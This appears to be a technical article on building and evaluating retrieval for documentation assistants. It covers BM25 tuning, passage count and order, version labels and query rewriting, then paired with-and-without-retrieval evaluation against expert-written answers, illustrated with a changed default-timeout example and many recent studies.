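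Tuning BM25 accounted for much of the improvement. On 100 questions with GPT-5.4, changing k1 from 0.9 to 25 and b from 0.4 to 1 raised accuracy from 64% to 82%. The documents average more than 5,000 words, so the length correction matters far more than it would for short documentation passages. The gain may also be smaller than it looks, because the same model and settings scored 73.3% on all 830 questions. Either the 100 questions were unusually easy or the settings fitted them too closely.

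Returning more documents per search improved the search results more than it helped the agent. When each search returned five documents, the results contained 70.5% of the documents needed. With 1,000 documents per search, this rose to 95.8%. But the agent looks at only a few excerpts at a time, and the share of needed documents it saw peaked at 74.7%, with 50 documents per search.

The comparison with embeddings is less clear. With GPT-5, Pi-Serini scored 74.6% and an earlier agent using embeddings scored 73.0%, but the earlier agent received only five results per search and could not page further, so the two were not tested under equal conditions. An earlier GPT-5 agent using BM25 with the same restriction scored 58.3%, which suggests that shallow searching and untuned settings had made BM25 look much weaker than it was.

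Grep also works well on this benchmark, as long as the collection is small enough. In *Beyond Semantic Similarity*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave Claude Sonnet 4.6 ordinary file commands and no index. It answered 80.0% of the questions correctly, compared with 69.0% for the same model with embedding retrieval. The embedding agent had retrieved a correct document for 142 of the 176 questions that only the file-searching agent got right. As in *BM25 Wins at Scale*, the advantage came from reading the documents more closely.

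That advantage also disappeared as the collection grew. When Li and colleagues added unrelated web pages to the collection, accuracy on a sample of 100 questions fell by 13.6 points at 200,000 documents and was 37.5% at 400,000.

Ranking the files before running grep seems to solve much of this problem. *A New Role for Relevance* (2026) describes an agent that uses embeddings to sort the documents, then runs grep through them in that order. On 100 BrowseComp-Plus questions, it scored 84% with about 24 tool calls per question, compared with 78% and 99 calls for plain grep. With a million documents it still scored 79%, ten points more than an agent that first used BM25 to select a smaller set of files.

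Sen and colleagues compared grep with embeddings on 116 questions about long chat histories. When search results went straight into the model's prompt, grep did better for all ten combinations of model and agent software. When the software saved the results to a file for the model to open, embeddings did better for five of the ten.

The study's two experiments also produced conflicting results. For Claude Opus 4.6 in the researchers' own software, with the full chat history, grep scored 93.1% and embeddings 83.6% in the first experiment, but grep scored 89.7% and embeddings 92.2% in the second. The study is better evidence that agent software affects the result than that either search method is superior.

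An agent can also write more exact queries than a user would. In *Rethinking Agentic RAG* (Zeng, Deng and colleagues, 2026), an agent searches a BM25 index using AND, OR, NOT, exact phrases and a separate title field. For the timeout question, it could search for `title:"version 3" AND default AND timeout`, which would exclude the version 2 page even if the index stored no version labels.

On a large Wikipedia collection, this agent answered 71.7% of questions correctly, and an agent using RRF search answered 71.6%. The BM25 index took 1.3 hours to build, compared with 52 hours for the RRF system. The RRF agent did better on smaller collections (80.7% to 78.4%) and with a weaker model. Exact queries therefore suit a model that is good at revising a failed search.

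Documentation questions are often simpler than those in any of these benchmarks. If one passage contains the default timeout, a single search should be enough, and an agent adds delay and cost. An agent is more useful for a question such as "Which defaults changed between version 2 and version 3?", which may require reading dozens of pages.

### How many passages to retrieve

Raising the retrieval depth k makes the prompt more likely to contain the answer. In the worked BM25 example, the version 3 page ranks second, so k must be at least 2 to include it.

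The benefit of retrieval depends on whether the search can find the answer. In *Know Before You Fetch* (2026), a small model, Qwen3-8B, answered 54.1% of general-knowledge questions correctly without retrieval. Five passages from a pool that usually contained the answer raised this to 84.1%, but five from a much larger Wikipedia index raised it only to 55.5%. Retrieving ten passages instead of five did not lower accuracy in any of the main tests.

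Retrieving more passages helps more with questions that need several of them. On the smallest collection in *BM25 Wins at Scale*, retrieving five passages found at least one right passage for 94.7% of answerable questions, but all of the right ones for only 56.4%. *Evidence Interfaces Shape How Retrieval-Augmented Readers Use Support* (2026) reports that going from five BM25 passages to ten recovered much of the lost accuracy on two of three sets of multi-step questions. On the third, which had longer chains of reasoning, ten was still too few.

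Extra text can also lower accuracy, even when it isn't misleading. *TAEC* (2026) kept the page with the answer in the prompt and added text from unrelated documents. Accuracy on questions about visual documents fell from 78.8% to 74.8% with 16,000 added tokens, and to 73.6% with 32,000.

Passages from a real search can do more damage, because they resemble the question. *Do RAG Systems Suffer From Positional Bias?* (Cuconasu, Filice and colleagues, 2025) found at least one highly distracting passage in the top ten for more than 60% of the questions in one set of tests. For the timeout question, ten passages might include the upgrade guide's old value, a timeout for a different component and a forum reply about version 1.

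These opposing effects explain why studies disagree about the best k. *DeepEra* (2026) reports that five passages worked best on scientific questions. With more than ten, answer quality fell even though recall still rose slightly. *A Unified Model and Document Representation for On-Device Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) suggests that one or two documents are enough with a strong search method, because it usually ranks the right one at the top, but that BM25's weaker rankings benefit from more.

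Giving agents more results per search may barely change their accuracy. In *Can Search Agents Correct Their Own Errors?* (2026), researchers gave agents a wrong hint and raised the number of results per search from five to 20. The share of the right documents that the searches found rose by 8.6 percentage points, but accuracy changed by only 0.5 points, with a margin of error of more than five points either way.

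Another option is to start with a few passages and let the model request more. In *Evidence-Inference Reconstruction* (2026), a model could request up to two extra paragraphs for each of 6,000 questions. This made 211 answers exactly right, but 83 answers that had been right no longer were. The model requested more on almost half the questions, including 1,260 that it had already answered exactly right, so its requests were not a good sign that it needed more text.

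For documentation, retrieving five to ten passages per question is a reasonable place to start. The builder can record, for each test question, the rank of the first passage that answers it. Suppose the top three passages include an answer for 80% of questions, the top five for 92% and the top ten for 94%. Going from five passages to ten doubles the text and can help with at most 2% of the questions that a single passage can answer. The builder should also compare the final answers with each number of passages, because finding the right passage more often does not guarantee better answers.

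### Where to put each passage

Models often use information at the beginning or end of a long prompt better than information in the middle. *Lost at the End* (2026) traces this finding to 2024 work by Liu and colleagues. Later studies found that the pattern varies between model families. *Who is in the Spotlight* (2025) reports that, on questions about charts, accuracy for evidence in the middle fell further as the number of retrieved items grew.

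Some builders put the highest-ranked passages at the two ends of the prompt. Cuconasu and colleagues found that this kind of rearrangement did no better than shuffling the passages at random, and that position had only a marginal overall effect with real search results. A passage in a favourable position has more influence on the answer whether it is useful or distracting, and a real search often ranks both kinds near the top.

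Keeping the passages in ranked order is therefore a sensible default. It is simple, and if the prompt grows too long, the program can drop the lowest-ranked passages from the end. With only five short passages, the model is less likely to overlook those in the middle. A builder who needs 30 passages should test the order with the model they plan to use, since results for one model may not apply to another.

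### Labels and layout

The labels in the first example prompt gave only a page title and a version. A fuller label could look like this:

```
[2] Title: Configuration guide > Connections
    Product: Client library
    Applies to: version 3
    Last updated: March 2026
    Text: The default timeout is 5,000 milliseconds.
```

If nobody knows which version a passage covers, labelling it "version unknown" is safer than leaving it unlabelled, because a model may treat an unlabelled passage as current.

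A date is useful for service notices and pages without version numbers, but it can mislead on versioned pages. If a writer corrects a spelling mistake on the version 2 page after the release of version 3, the version 2 page will have the later date. The label should therefore identify the date as that of the last edit.

Labels can also be too simple. The upgrade guide is about version 3 but includes the old default from version 2, so the label "Describes changes from version 2 to version 3" is more accurate than "Applies to: version 3".

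The prompt in *BM25 Wins at Scale* has the same order and much the same instructions as the first example prompt, but also asks for a concise answer. For versioned documentation, the builder could add this instruction: "If the passages give different values, use the one for the version in the question, and name that version in your answer." A version 3 user who gets the answer "30 seconds in version 2" can then see that it applies to a different version.

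### The user's words or a rewritten query

The search query does not have to match what the user typed. *Embeddings vs. Grep* includes an example from pandas, a Python library for data analysis. A developer had titled a change "DOC: DataFrame.reset_index names param can't be a tuple as docs state". The words "DOC" and "docs" raised the BM25 scores of documentation files, and the right code file ranked eighth. When a language model rewrote the description to state the behaviour directly, the file ranked first.

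The same researchers had a language model write likely function names, module names and error terms, then added these to the original query. This raised BM25's nDCG@10 by 0.11 to 0.19 on four sets of Python questions. BM25 then scored at least as well as embeddings on every set. The added words raised the score for embeddings by only 0.03 to 0.07.

The gain came from exact names. BM25 still scored lower than embeddings when ordinary search phrases were added to the query. Automatically adding words from the top-ranked results lowered BM25's score.

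These were well-known public projects, so the language model may have learned the names in training. With a company's private product, it would have to guess them. It could also supply a name from version 2 that version 3 no longer uses, which would direct the search towards the wrong page. A list of current setting names from the documentation would reduce this risk.

When a program writes the search query, adding to the user's original words is safer than replacing them. The program should copy version numbers, error codes and quoted names exactly. The BM25 tool in *BM25 Wins at Scale* requires an agent's first search to use the original question but lets the agent reword later searches. Hsu and colleagues instruct their agent to prefer short keyword searches over long rewritten sentences.

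Follow-up questions are the main exception. If a user asks about the default timeout and then types "And in version 3?", the program has to rewrite the second question as "default timeout version 3" before searching. The final prompt should still include the user's question, so that an error in the rewritten query affects only the search.

### Starting choices

| Situation | Where to start |
| --- | --- |
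| Users quote setting names, commands or error codes | BM25 |
| Users describe problems in their own words | BM25 and embeddings, merged |
| One search method clearly wins on the test questions | The better method, or a weighted mix that favours it |
| The answer is spread across many pages | An agent that searches with BM25 |
| Several versions have near-identical pages | A version filter, with version labels in the prompt |
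| The right passage often ranks just below the cut-off | A larger k |
| The right passage is in the prompt but the answer is wrong | Clearer labels, then a smaller k |
| The question depends on earlier messages | A rewritten query that keeps exact names and numbers |

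## Measuring what retrieval adds to the model alone

A retrieval system can do well on its test questions and still add little, because the model might have answered most of them from memory. To measure what retrieval adds, an evaluator gives the same model the same questions with and without the retrieved passages in the prompt, then counts the answers that retrieval fixed (right only with the passages) and those it broke (right only without them).

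### Setting up the two runs

The model version, its settings, the questions and the grading rules should be the same in both runs. The closed-book prompt also needs its own permission to abstain:

```
Answer the question.
If you do not know the answer, reply that you cannot answer.

Question: What is the default timeout in version 3?
```

Without the second line, the model would probably abstain less often in the closed-book run, and the evaluator might wrongly attribute the difference to the passages.

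The instruction given with the passages also affects the result. *RAG-Stress* (2026) tests a strict instruction, which tells the model to rely on the documents even if they appear mistaken, and a soft one, which lets it prefer its own knowledge when the documents contradict well-known facts. Suppose the search returns only the version 2 page, but the model remembers the version 3 default. The strict instruction makes the model more likely to replace its correct answer with the version 2 default, "30 seconds". The evaluator should use the same instruction as the finished system.

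The grader, whether a person or a judge model, should not know which run produced each answer. Expert-written answers can serve as the reference or as a third set to compare.

Models can also answer the same prompt differently each time. Running the closed-book test twice shows how many answers change by chance. If six correct answers turn wrong between two identical runs, the evaluator should expect that a few of the "broken" answers in the real comparison also changed by chance.

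### A worked case with 200 questions

Suppose an evaluator tests 200 questions about the product with the changed timeout. Each row of this table shows what happened to one group of closed-book answers when the model received BM25 passages:

| Model alone | Correct with BM25 | Wrong with BM25 | Abstained with BM25 | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Correct | 105 | 15 | 0 | 120 |
| Wrong | 17 | 32 | 1 | 50 |
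| Abstained | 18 | 11 | 1 | 30 |
| Total | 140 | 58 | 2 | 200 |

Retrieval fixed 35 answers and broke 15, so accuracy rose from 60% to 70%.

To check whether this difference could be luck, the evaluator can use McNemar's test, which considers only the 50 questions that the model got right in one run but not the other. If retrieval made no difference, each of these questions would be equally likely to be right in either run. The chance of a split at least as uneven as 35 to 15, in either direction, would then be about 0.7%, so luck is an unlikely explanation.

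The same counts give a margin of error for the gain:

```
gain = (fixed − broken) / questions
     = (35 − 15) / 200 = 10 points

standard error = √(fixed + broken − (fixed − broken)² / questions) / questions
               = √(50 − 2) / 200 = 3.5 points
```

The 95% range extends about two standard errors on either side of the gain, from 3 to 17 points. If the evaluator had treated the paired runs as two separate samples, the range would have been wider, from about 1 to 19 points.

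A report should give both the number of answers that retrieval fixed and the number it broke, because the same net gain can be strong or weak evidence. If retrieval had fixed 60 answers and broken 40, accuracy would also have risen by 10 points, but a split at least that uneven would occur by chance almost 6% of the time.

Small test sets can detect only large differences. If a quarter of the answers change, as in this case, 200 questions give about an 80% chance of detecting a true gain of 10 points. For a gain of 5 points, the same chance requires almost 800 questions. *Beyond Top-K* (2026) compared BM25 with another search system on 51 questions, enough to detect only differences of about 28 points or more. Of the 22 questions that only one system got right, BM25 got 9 and the other system got 13. The researchers rightly say that this result is not evidence that the two systems are equally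 good.

### Counting abstentions and wrong answers

In the worked case, the ten-point gain came from the model answering more questions. Alone, the model answered 170 questions and got 120 of them (70.6%) right. With BM25, it answered 198 and got 140 (70.7%) right. Retrieved passages can make a model more likely to answer even when they don't contain the information needed.

Confident errors rose from 50 to 58. The 15 broken answers account for some of the new errors, and another 11 came from questions the model had abstained on. The counts of fixed and broken answers exclude those 11 because the model did not answer them correctly in either run.

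Whether retrieval is worthwhile therefore depends on the cost of a wrong answer. Suppose a right answer is worth 1 point, an abstention is worth 0, and a wrong answer costs c points. The model alone scores 120 − 50c, and the model with BM25 scores 140 − 58c:

| Cost of a wrong answer (c) | Alone | With BM25 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 120 | 140 |
| 1 | 70 | 82 |
| 2 | 20 | 24 |
| 2.5 | −5 | −5 |
| 4 | −80 | −92 |

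Retrieval is worse than the model alone once a wrong answer does more than 2.5 times as much harm as a right one does good. A wrong timeout value could easily do that much harm if it takes a server down, since a right one only saves the minute it takes to look it up.

At a penalty of 2.5 points per wrong answer, however, both systems score below zero, so a system that never answered would do better than either. With a penalty this high, the model needs to abstain more often, with or without retrieval. If each abstention also loses 0.1 points, retrieval compares better, and the penalty at which the two systems tie rises from 2.5 to 2.85 points.

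Retrieval can also make a model abstain more. In *MuninAI* (2026), a study of a research assistant, adding five retrieved documents to the prompt lowered the accuracy of three models by 18 to 31 percentage points. When the search missed the relevant document, the two Qwen models declined to answer because it was missing, even though they could attempt the question without any documents.

The third model, gpt-oss-20b, failed differently. With the documents in its prompt, it ended its turn without a final answer on 162 of 199 questions. Recording empty replies separately from wrong answers and abstentions helps evaluators avoid concluding from accuracy alone that the documents misled the model.

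### Documentation for less common libraries

Some of the largest reported gains from BM25 come from programming documentation. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *When LLMs Meet API Documentation*, tested four models on 1,017 APIs from four less common Python libraries. An API here is a function or similar command that a library offers programmers. Fewer than 100,000 code files on GitHub import each of these libraries, compared with more than five million for pandas.

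Each task gave the model a few lines of code and the output that the finished program should produce. The model had to supply one missing call to the library, and the researchers ran the result to check it. In the retrieval runs, BM25 added five documentation pages, each describing one API. These are the average success rates for the four models:

| Library | Alone | With BM25 | Relative gain |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
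| Polars | 18% | 59% | 220% |
| Ibis | 19% | 57% | 195% |
| GeoPandas | 22% | 63% | 189% |
| Ivy | 41% | 76% | 83% |
| pandas, for comparison | 56% | 80% | 42% |

The four less common libraries all gained roughly 35 to 40 percentage points, so their relative gains, which range from 83% to 220%, exaggerate the differences between them. Ivy's relative gain is smaller mainly because the models already did better on it without retrieval, perhaps because its functions resemble those of better-known libraries.

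Retrieval broke few answers. For Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, the strongest of the four models, it fixed 44.9% of the answers and broke 4.1%, a ratio of about 11 to 1, compared with a little over 2 to 1 in the invented case.

BM25 also found the right page unusually often, ranking it in the top five for 72% to 94% of tasks in most tests, compared with 21% to 72% for the better of two embedding models.

But the design of the main runs favoured BM25. Chen and colleagues built each task from an example in the documentation, then left that example on the page. In one task, the model received lines that create two arrays, x and y, and had to write the line that adds them. The page for Ivy's "add" function contained the same lines, followed by the missing call, `ivy.add(x, y)`. BM25 could find the page by matching whole lines of code, and the model could then copy the answer. The researchers chose this design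 to find the upper limit of what retrieval could do.

After the examples were deleted from the documentation, none of the three search methods found the right page for more than 33% of tasks. When Qwen2.5-Coder-32B was given five pages retrieved by BM25, its success rates on the four libraries fell from 66–82% with the examples to 22–39% without them.

A fairer test used 133 Ivy functions whose documentation had several examples. The researchers built the task from one example and left a different one on the page. BM25 found the right page much less often than before and did no better than the stronger embedding model. The researchers therefore skipped the search and gave each model the right page:

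| Model | Alone | Right page, different example | Right page, no example |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | 55.6% | 83.5% | 84.2% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 43.6% | 78.9% | 82.7% |
| DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Lite | 40.6% | 69.2% | 79.7% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | 44.4% | 66.2% | 78.2% |

The models gained 28 points on average even though they could not copy the answer, so the documentation itself was useful. But because the researchers supplied the page, this run measures the gain from a perfect search, which BM25 does not provide.

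All four models did even better when the page had no example, because they tended to copy details from the example that didn't fit the task. One task needed the setting "SAME", but the model copied "VALID" from the page's example. A fifth model, trained to reason at length before answering, did slightly better with the example than without it.

Users usually ask a documentation assistant questions in plain language. In a further test on Polars, GPT-4o wrote a plain-language request for each task. BM25 found the right page for only 31% of requests, but retrieval still raised the average success rate from 21% to 43%. Pages for other functions may have helped by showing the library's general style. Even this test was probably easier than real use, because GPT-4o had read the documentation page before writing each request and could have borrowed its wording.

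For someone building a documentation assistant, the doubling on Polars is a better guide than the 220% gain in the main run. The models are also small or old by late-2026 standards, and newer ones may answer questions about these libraries better without retrieval.

### An examination and a programming task

Two studies from 2026 also compare BM25 with no retrieval. Hwang and colleagues, whose reactor operator examination has 697 usable questions, ran the model Gemma 4 31B without passages, then with each of their two ways of splitting the handbooks:

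| Model | No passages | Fixed-length passages | Section-based passages |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original | 51.9% | 62.3% | 64.6% |
| After training on practice questions | 75.6% | 79.8% | 77.6% |

Retrieval added 10 to 13 points to the original model's score but only 2 to 4 to the trained model's, probably because training had already taught the model much of what the handbooks would have supplied. Human candidates need 80% to pass. The original model passed none of the 14 exam papers in the test, with or without retrieval. The trained model passed four without retrieval and eight when given retrieved fixed-length passages.

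Retrieval also lowered accuracy on some questions, which the average does not show. On the 136 questions that included a figure, fixed-length passages lowered the original model's accuracy from 71.3% to 62.5%. The retrieved text could not show the model anything about the figure. On the other 561 questions, the same passages raised accuracy from 47.2% to 62.2%.

Hwang and colleagues note that comparisons like these depend on the questions whose result changes, but they report no paired test. For the trained model, section-based passages produced 14 more correct answers overall. That gain is very unlikely to be luck if retrieval corrected 20 answers and made 6 others wrong, but it could easily be luck if the counts were 100 and 86.

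The examination differs from a documentation service in two ways. Its questions are multiple choice, so a model can score about 25% by guessing and gains little by abstaining. The search query also included all four answer options, which users don't usually supply, and the correct option may have contained words that led BM25 to the right passage.

Wu and colleagues tested a harder task, in which ten open-weight models wrote programs for pandapower, a library for simulating power grids. The test had 2,000 plain-language requests. A program succeeded if it ran on the first attempt and produced the right value.

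| Documentation in the prompt | Average success | Average prompt length |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 5.8% | 182 tokens |
| Pages found by BM25 | 11.0% | 4,189 tokens |
| Pages found by embeddings | 12.1% | not given |
| Entries chosen for the functions needed | 36.7% | 1,451 tokens |

BM25 helped every model and nearly doubled the average success rate, but 89% of the programs still failed. The documentation could have helped much more than it did with BM25. The most successful method estimated which functions a request would need and supplied their documentation entries. It used about a third as many tokens as BM25 and was more than three times as successful.

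That method had the advantage of being prepared for pandapower. On two other grid-simulation libraries, for which it had not been prepared, ordinary embedding retrieval did clearly better in four of six comparisons. For example, embedding retrieval raised Llama-70B's success rate from 3.3% to 63.3% on OpenDSS, but only from 5.0% to 11.1% on pandapower. The documentation for the other two libraries was compact, which may have made the right entries easier to find. These tests had only 90 tasks per library, and none used BM25.

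The success rates also depend on how the researchers checked the programs. Engineers reviewed programs from a full version of the method, which includes rounds of repair, and estimated that about one in five of those that produced the right number had carried out the wrong analysis. A paired comparison cannot correct for this, because a right number from a wrong analysis counts as a success in either run.

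### An early test on Microsoft's documentation

An older study, *Empower Large Language Model to Perform Better on Industrial Domain-Specific Question Answering* (Yang, Zhao and colleagues, 2023), is closer to ordinary technical support. It introduces MSQA, a collection of 32,000 questions and accepted answers from Microsoft's support forum. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 answered test questions first without documentation and then with three passages from the documentation for Azure, Microsoft's cloud service.

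BM25 raised the average similarity between GPT-4's answers and the accepted answers from 67.94 to 68.30 on a scale of 0 to 100. Yang and colleagues suggest that the differences were small because the models had already learned something about Azure in training. The questions were also long, averaging about 350 tokens, so BM25 had many incidental words to match.

The similarity score is a poor measure of correctness, however. It compares embeddings of the two answers, and the embeddings of "The default timeout is 30 seconds" and "The default timeout is 5 seconds" are probably very close. Retrieval could have corrected many such details without changing the score much.

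The two averages also cover different sets of answers. GPT-4 answered 76.22% of the questions alone and 73.89% with BM25, and the researchers excluded unanswered questions when they calculated similarity. A model that stopped answering its hardest questions could therefore raise its average without improving any answer. Counting the answers that retrieval fixed and broke across all the questions avoids this problem.

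Scores based on shared words have similar weaknesses. *When Retrieval Doesn't Help* (2026) tested Llama 3.1-8B on medical questions with four search methods, and the average text-overlap scores ranged only from 21.3 to 21.8. Either the choice of search method made little difference, or the score was too crude to show the difference.

### Rare, private and recently changed facts

Retrieval can help only when the model lacks a fact that the documentation contains. In 2022, Mallen, Asai and colleagues released PopQA, a set of questions about subjects ranging from famous to obscure. Without retrieval, models answered questions about famous subjects fairly well but did poorly on obscure ones. Retrieval helped most with the obscure subjects and sometimes caused wrong answers about famous ones.

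*Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models* (2026), a survey of research on rare facts, similarly reports that retrieval works particularly well for facts that appeared after a model's training, and often lowers accuracy when the model already has enough knowledge to answer without it. The results for Python libraries fit this pattern, since the models gained less on pandas than on the four less common libraries.

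Stronger models can answer more from their training, so retrieval adds less. *Assessing Language Models for Scientific Applications* (Radha, Meyerhofer and colleagues, 2026), a study from Los Alamos National Laboratory, tested models on 250 questions about inertial confinement fusion, which produces fusion by compressing fuel. Two research agents, rather than BM25, gathered the reading material.

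| Model | Alone | With the URSA agent | With Open Deep Research |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemma 4 | 34.7 | 48.5 | 49.4 |
| GPT-5.4 | 63.2 | 63.9 | 64.5 |

The smaller model, Gemma 4, gained about 14 points. GPT-5.4's gain of about one point could have been chance, even though its score left plenty of room for improvement. Many of the models' errors were in calculations, which retrieved text may not fix. The questions mostly cover established physics, so the result is weak evidence of how much retrieval helps with facts that change.

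Strong models still have gaps in their knowledge. *ListQA* (2026) asked models for lists of facts, with and without the Wikipedia page that contained them. The strongest models did worse on complicated lists than on simple ones from memory, but having the page removed most of that difference. It also changed which models did best. Gemma 4 31B scored below GPT-5.4 mini from memory and above it with the page, so scores measured without documents are a poor basis for choosing a model for a retrieval system.

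For recently changed facts, the closest evidence with strong models comes from LibEvoBench, where adding a description of the required function improved results. The researchers supplied those descriptions, so it is unclear how much of the gain would remain if BM25 had to find them.

A model can only guess at a private fact, such as an internal server's timeout, unless the fact was in its training data, so there are almost no correct answers for retrieval to make wrong. A closed-book run is still useful because it shows how often the model abstains and how often it invents a value.

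In principle, a program could retrieve only when retrieval would help. Dado, Carmel and Kurland (2026) tested this idea in *Predicting the Benefit of Retrieval Augmentation in Open-Domain Question Answering*, using BM25, Wikipedia and two fairly small models. Retrieval improved answers on average, but for one of the models, answer quality fell on more than 30% of the questions in HotpotQA, a dataset whose questions require combining several facts. They measured quality on a continuous scale, so many of those drops may have been too small to turn a right answer into a wrong one.

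The rarity of a question's words barely predicted whether retrieval would help, and the BM25 scores of the results were only slightly better predictors. The best predictor compared the finished answers with and without retrieval, which requires generating both every time. Using such predictions to decide when to retrieve did better than always retrieving. But Dado and colleagues trained the best predictors on 24,000 questions with known answers for each dataset, far more than most documentation teams have.

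A team with a few hundred questions can instead sort them by the kind of fact they ask for. Suppose 60 of the 200 questions in the worked case concern settings that changed in version 3:

| Questions about | Number | Fixed | Broken | Net gain |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Settings that changed in version 3 | 60 | 27 | 3 | +24 |
| Settings that did not change | 140 | 8 | 12 | −4 |

All of the net gain comes from the changed settings. The loss on the others could easily be luck, since 20 fair coin flips would split at least as unevenly as 8 to 12 about half the time. Turning retrieval off for those questions would be premature, especially as any setting could change in version 4. The team would learn more by reading the 12 broken answers and the passages retrieved for them.

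## Comparing with expert-written and expert-edited answers

Running a model with and without retrieval shows what the passages add. To judge whether the model's answers are as good as those of someone who knows the product, an evaluator needs to compare them with expert answers to the same questions. How the experts produced their answers affects what this comparison can show.

### Written, edited and approved answers

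An expert can write an answer from scratch, correct a model's draft, or read a finished answer and approve it.

| Expert's task | What the answer can show | Main weakness |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Write from scratch | How the system compares with a person | The expert may have been in a hurry or left things out |
| Correct a draft | What a support team would send, and which errors it had to fix | Errors the editor missed remain, in the model's own wording |
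| Approve an answer | That an expert saw nothing wrong with it | The expert may not have checked the facts |

Suppose the draft answer to the timeout question is "30 seconds". An expert who writes from scratch has to remember the version 3 default or look it up. An editor can approve the draft without doing either, because 30 seconds is a plausible timeout. An editor who approves 200 answers in an afternoon is even less likely to check the manual.

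Having people approve a model's suggestions can also inflate its measured accuracy. In *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025) asked 410 crowdworkers to label quotations from community discussions by theme. Some workers saw labels suggested by a model. They were no faster than the others, but they felt more confident and often accepted the suggestions. The model scored significantly higher when graded against these workers' labels than against labels from people who had worked alone.

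Themes are a matter of interpretation, so the workers had more room to agree with the model than an engineer checking a timeout would. But an engineer who doesn't look up the facts can also agree with the model when it is wrong. If the engineer approved "30 seconds" for the answer key, the model's error would be scored as correct and the right answer, "5,000 milliseconds", as wrong.

### Developers' questions about Firefox

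*A Comparison of Conversational Models and Humans in Answering Technical Questions* (Correia, Coutinho and colleagues, 2025) compared answers from people and GPT-4o to 52 questions asked in 2024 in chat rooms where developers discuss Firefox. GPT-4o answered each question once from memory and once with material retrieved from Firefox's source code and documentation. Retrieval used embeddings, not BM25. The human answers were the replies developers had originally posted in the chat, not edited drafts or carefully prepared references.

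Eight engineers from Mozilla, which develops Firefox, rated the answers without being told who or what had written them. Each engineer rated the answers to six questions that no other engineer saw, which gives 48 questions for the main comparison. All eight also rated the answers to the remaining four questions, and their agreement on these ranged from fair to substantial.

| Engineers' judgement | People | GPT-4o alone | GPT-4o with retrieval |
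| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Helpful | 79.2% | 54.2% | 75.0% |
| Comprehensive | 54.2% | 39.6% | 62.5% |
| Concise | 25.0% | 29.2% | 22.9% |
| Preferred in practice | 34.8% | 25.5% | 39.5% |

Retrieval clearly improved on GPT-4o alone. Correia and colleagues report a 5.4% probability that a gap in helpfulness this large would arise by chance, but they did not use a paired test. In their data, only the answer with retrieval was helpful on 12 questions, and only the answer without it was helpful on 2. A split this uneven would occur by chance about 1.3% of the time.

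The difference between retrieval and people is much less certain. On six questions only the human answer was helpful, and on four only the answer from GPT-4o with retrieval was. For comprehensiveness, the split was 14 to 10 in favour of retrieval. Both differences could easily be due to chance. So could the lead in preference, where the percentages correspond to about 17 choices against 15. With 48 questions, the study could also have missed a fairly large difference in either direction.

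The human replies were a modest standard for comparison. One developer apologised for not remembering a function's name because they were on their phone. During the rating, an engineer recognised one of their own replies, said they had written it in a rush, and preferred the answer with retrieval. These developers might have done much better with ten minutes and the documentation open. However, the researchers had removed questions where the reply only sent the person elsewhere, which probably raised the human score.

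The engineers did not rate correctness separately, although their comments mention some errors. When a developer asked how to make a Firefox build run faster, GPT-4o without retrieval recommended a build option that doesn't exist. The answer with retrieval was almost right, and the human reply was right.

The researchers also left out time-sensitive questions, including those about particular versions. They would have excluded the timeout question, so the study does not measure how often retrieval supplies a fact that is correct for a different release from the one the user asked about.

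### Reference answers from a help centre

*WixQA* (Cohen, Burg and colleagues, 2025) is closer to ordinary product support and includes BM25. Its test collection comes from Wix, which makes software for building websites, and includes a snapshot of 6,221 help articles. Experts had a different role in each of its three sets of questions.

For the first set, Wix's support experts wrote answers to 200 real customer questions. Three colleagues reviewed each answer, and at least two had to accept it. Two senior experts then checked the whole set. About 27% of the answers draw on more than one article.

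For the second set, a language model condensed conversations between customers and a support chatbot into short question-and-answer pairs. Experts discarded the unsuitable pairs, and annotators followed the instructions in each remaining answer to check that they solved the problem. This left 200 pairs. Following the instructions is a much stronger check than reading them, because a wrong menu name or a missing step stops the annotator.

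GPT-4o wrote the third set, with one question and answer for each help article. Two experts read a sample of 250 pairs and found more than 90% correct and relevant. That is good enough for training a search model, but if a tenth of the reference answers are wrong, we can't use them to tell which of two systems is better when their scores differ by only two or three points.

The researchers tested BM25 and an embedding model called E5, each supplying five documents to four language models. A judge model scored how much of the needed information the documents contained, then how well the final answer matched the reference. These are the scores with GPT-4o as the writer, on a scale from 0 to 1:

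| Reference answers | Documents from BM25 | Documents from E5 | Answers with BM25 | Answers with E5 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Written by experts | 0.73 | 0.81 | 0.83 | 0.85 |
| Condensed by a model, tested by people | 0.55 | 0.67 | 0.76 | 0.77 |
| Written by GPT-4o | 0.95 | 0.96 | 0.86 | 0.87 |

Embeddings found noticeably more of the needed information than BM25 for real customers' questions, but the final answers improved by only one or two points. GPT-4o may have filled some of the gaps from what it already knew about Wix's public help pages, but Cohen and colleagues did not test the models without retrieval, so there is no way to tell. On the questions that GPT-4o wrote, the two search methods were almost equal, probably because the model had reused each article's wording. A team that tests BM25 only on generated questions could easily overestimate how well it works.

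The expert-written answers also depend on the documentation, because Wix told its experts to copy from the help articles as far as possible and add nothing from their own experience. This makes the references consistent and easy to trace. But if an article is out of date, the expert's answer will be too, and a system that repeats the old fact will get full marks.

### People working with a retrieval assistant

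Another way to include people is to let them use the system. In *Seeking Information with RAG-Assistants*, Froma, Kouwenhoven and colleagues (2026) asked 112 people nine questions about a flight manual of more than 400 pages. The participants had no professional knowledge of the subject. They could read the manual, question an assistant that used embeddings to retrieve passages from it, or do both. They earned a bonus for correct answers. The researchers randomly assigned each person an assistant running a Llama model with 3, 8 or 70 billion parameters.

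The models mostly failed on their own, and retrieval improved their answers. People working with an assistant did significantly better than the same model with retrieval, at every model size. The largest model's advantage also shrank when people were involved. People using the 8-billion-parameter and 70-billion-parameter models did not differ significantly in accuracy, although both groups did better than those using the 3-billion-parameter model.

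It is unclear how much of this gain came from human judgement. The model with retrieval had one attempt at each question, but people could reword the question, split it into parts or paste in a relevant passage. A program that searched several times might have narrowed the gap. The study also had no group that worked from the manual alone, so it does not show that the assistant made people more accurate. Participants said they used only the assistant for 66% of their answers and only the manual for 7%.

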